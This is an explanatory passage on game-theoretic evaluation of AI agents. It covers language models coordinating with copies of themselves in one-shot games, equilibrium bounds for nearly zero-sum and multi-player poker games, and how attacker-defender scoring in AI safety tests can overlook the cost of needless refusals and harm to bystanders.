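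Larger games show the same gap. MacQueen and Wright cite DORA, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy in a version without messages. It did well against copies of itself but poorly against agents that played like humans. They also cite Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other limited hints, where separately trained agents can develop incompatible conventions. An agent's score with unfamiliar partners depends on how unfamiliar they are, since new runs of the same program may share habits that people don't have.

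### Language models that play copies of themselves

Language models might coordinate without training together if they reason in the same way. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* by generating one-round games and having thirteen models play against copies of themselves. The researchers told each copy that it was playing the same model and should maximise its own reward. The copies couldn't communicate, and each answered with a probability for every action.

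Seven types of two-player game counted towards the results, including the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the battle of the sexes, with between two and ten actions per player. If $a$ is the copies' total payoff, $N$ the lowest total in any symmetric equilibrium, $O$ the best possible total and $W$ the worst, the score is

$$s = \frac{a - N}{O - N} \ \text{ if } a \ge N, \qquad s = \frac{a - N}{N - W} \ \text{ if } a < N .$$

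A score of 0 therefore matches the worst symmetric equilibrium, while 1 and −1 are the highest and lowest possible totals. This score and exploitability can rank outcomes in opposite orders. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, mutual defection scores 0 and has a NashConv of 0, while mutual cooperation scores 1 and has a NashConv of 4.

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types, but only between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, the battle of the sexes and public goods games, in which a contribution benefits both players but costs the one who makes it. The other eleven models were open-weight and had at most 14 billion parameters. Most scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma, and larger ones didn't consistently do better than smaller ones.

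Games that reward choosing different actions were the hardest for the open-weight models, and several scored below −0.5. Two copies of a model that choose the same action with near certainty will match almost every time. Two players flipping coins would do better, so failing to randomise greatly lowers the models' scores even though neither player is trying to exploit the other.

These games must be among GPT-5.6 Luna's four strong types, since they aren't among its three weak ones. In a symmetric game of this kind with two actions, the copies could not score above 0 if both used the same probabilities, so Luna's copies must have used different ones. This may be because the researchers addressed one copy as Player 1 and the other as Player 2, which gives each a role to reason from.

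The researchers also rotated the order of the actions so that a preference for the first option would not look like coordination. This works only if the two copies get different orders, because two copies that always pick the first option will still match if the order is the same.

Coordination was much weaker in games between teams of two or three copies. With three actions per player, most of the open-weight models scored below 0 in nearly every type of game. Sinishaw and colleagues left out Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna because of cost, so the results don't show whether stronger models also coordinate poorly.

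None of these scores measures play with unfamiliar partners. A model that cooperates because it expects a copy of itself to reason the same way might do badly with a different model or a person. The scores also use only total payoff, so they don't show how the copies divided it.

### Games that are nearly zero-sum

Many games are zero-sum apart from a small shared loss or gain, and the guarantees mostly still hold for these games. Suppose the first player's payoff is $U$ and the second's is $-U + C$, where $C$ depends on how the game goes but varies by at most $D$. Call a pair of policies an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium if neither player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching. Then any $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of this game is an $(\varepsilon + D)$-equilibrium of the zero-sum game with payoffs $U$ and $-U$.

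The proof takes a few lines. Let $(x, y)$ be the $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, and write $u$ and $c$ for the expected values of $U$ and $C$. The first player has the same payoffs in both games, so it still can't gain more than $\varepsilon$. For the second player and any other policy $y'$,

$$-u(x, y') + c(x, y') \;\le\; -u(x, y) + c(x, y) + \varepsilon ,$$

and therefore

$$u(x, y) - u(x, y') \;\le\; \varepsilon + c(x, y) - c(x, y') \;\le\; \varepsilon + D .$$

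The left side is what the second player would gain by switching to $y'$ in the zero-sum game. The last step holds because an average of $C$ can't fall outside the range of $C$.

Adding the two players' possible gains gives a NashConv of at most $2\varepsilon + D$ in the zero-sum game. Since NashConv is the sum of the two players' shortfalls, as shown earlier, the first player's policy guarantees at least $v - 2\varepsilon - D$, where $v$ is the value of the zero-sum game. For example, suppose the second player in Kuhn poker pays the house 0.02 chips whenever a bet is called. Then $D = 0.02$, and at any exact equilibrium the first player's policy loses at most 1/18 + 0.02 chips per hand on average against any opponent.

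A solver can also work in the other direction, ignoring the common interest and finding an equilibrium of the zero-sum game in which the first player's payoff is half the difference between the two players' original payoffs. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) describes this method and shows that, in the original game, neither player then uses an action more than $D/2$ worse than its best one. Linear programming solves the zero-sum game easily, while researchers know of no efficient method for finding exact equilibria in every two-player game.

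The bound is useful only when $D$ is small. In the prisoner's dilemma above, total payoff varies by 4 and each player's payoff by 5, so the bound is almost uninformative.

MacQueen and Wright extend the idea to more players. They look for a nearby game in which each player's payoff is the sum of separate two-player constant-sum games, one against each opponent. If every payoff is within $\delta$ of this simpler game's, and nobody can gain more than $\gamma$ by deviating in any of the separate two-player games, then an agent among $n$ players loses at most

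$$(n - 1)\gamma + 2\delta$$

compared with its training payoff. The result covers whichever opponents and policies the researcher has checked for these two conditions.

They tested this in three-player Leduc poker, using policies from 30 randomly started runs of CFR+ at a time. On average, $\delta$ was 0.009 and $\gamma$ was 0.004, so the bound is about 0.026 chips. The bound averaged 2.5 times the largest loss they found when policies from different runs played each other, so the largest losses were around 0.01 chips. In a toy version of Hanabi, where separately trained agents often fail when they play together, $\delta$ and $\gamma$ were much higher.

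These figures cover only opponents who also learned through CFR+. A pair of opponents willing to lose chips to hurt the third player could do more damage. CFR isn't guaranteed to reach equilibrium with three players, but it comes close in this game. In the same experiments, MacQueen and Wright found that a player could gain at most 0.017 chips by switching policy after CFR training, and at most 0.013 after CFR+. Those gains are much smaller than the 0.130 chips Nick Abou Risk and Duane Szafron found for CFR in 2010, which researchers took as a sign that CFR doesn't work in this game.

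### Attackers and defenders

Researchers often test the safety of AI systems by setting up a contest between an attacker, who tries to make the system do something harmful, and a defender, who tries to prevent it. This looks like a two-player zero-sum game if a successful attack is the defender's only loss. Cai and colleagues describe a simple contest of this kind between evaders and inspectors. Each evader chooses an exit and scores a point if no inspector is watching it; otherwise the inspectors get the point. The total always equals the number of evaders, so the game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game.

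Inspectors at a real border also delay innocent travellers, and an AI system that refuses harmful requests will sometimes refuse harmless ones. Suppose a system receives 1,000 ambiguous requests, of which 10 are attacks. If it refuses them all, its attack success rate is zero. In a game scored only on attack success, neither side could improve on that outcome, so its NashConv is also zero. But the system has refused 990 harmless requests. If each needless refusal does one unit of harm and each successful attack does 50, refusing everything does 990 units of harm and answering everything does 500. Refusing everything is the better of the two only if an attack does more than 99 units of harm.

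An evaluator can fix this without giving up worst-case scoring. Let $h(d, a)$ be the harm done when the defender uses policy $d$ and the attacker uses $a$, and let $r(d)$ be the loss from needless refusals. The attacker's payoff is $h$ and the defender's is $-h - r$, so the game isn't zero-sum. Changing the attacker's payoff to $h + r$ makes it zero-sum. The attacker can't affect $r$, so its best responses and possible gains from switching stay the same, and so does NashConv. The worst-case guarantees apply again, now to the combined loss from attacks and refusals.

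The trick doesn't work if harm to third parties depends on what the attacker does. For example, an attacker might either steal an operator's records, worth 5 points, or flood its service with traffic, worth 1. The operator loses what the attacker gains, and can block only one kind of attack at a time. Bystanders lose 2 points from a successful theft and 20 from a successful flood. At the equilibrium between attacker and operator, the operator guards its records five sixths of the time, and the attacker chooses the flood five sixths of the time. The operator loses only 5/6 of a point on average, while bystanders lose about 14. If the operator always blocked the flood, the attacker would choose theft, and the operator would lose 5 points and bystanders 2. The equilibrium has zero exploitability but does more than twice as much total harm as always blocking the flood.

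A low exploitability score is useful only to the extent that the game's payoffs reflect what people care about. The best-response calculation takes those payoffs as given, so the score does not show whether they leave out something important.

#### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The main argument for worst-case scoring is that attackers look for weaknesses and share what they find. For example, averaging the Go program KataGo's results against its past opponents would have missed the ring-shaped trap that a trained adversary later revealed. A worst-case guarantee also doesn't require predicting who the attackers will be or what they want. Tennenholtz prefers such guarantees for this reason when machines can fail and other participants may not be rational.

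The objection to worst-case scores is that real opponents have their own aims and losses they want to avoid. A thief who wants to steal records gains nothing from causing the greatest possible damage. Preparing for an opponent who would accept any loss to do harm can make an agent refuse to cooperate with willing partners, like the hunter in the stag hunt who settles for hares. Worst-case scores can also stop being informative. If a persistent enough attacker can eventually break every system, all systems get the same score, even if one takes a minute to break and another a year.

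Part of this objection is about which opponents the test allows. MacQueen and Wright's vulnerability measure works with any set of opponents, so an evaluator could limit attackers to a certain budget, or to actions that serve their own interests, and take the worst case within that set. This would distinguish the system that breaks in a minute from the one that lasts a year. But the guarantee would cover only the attackers in the set. An evaluator who had chosen KataGo's attackers from the Go players known at the time would have left out the adversary that beat it.
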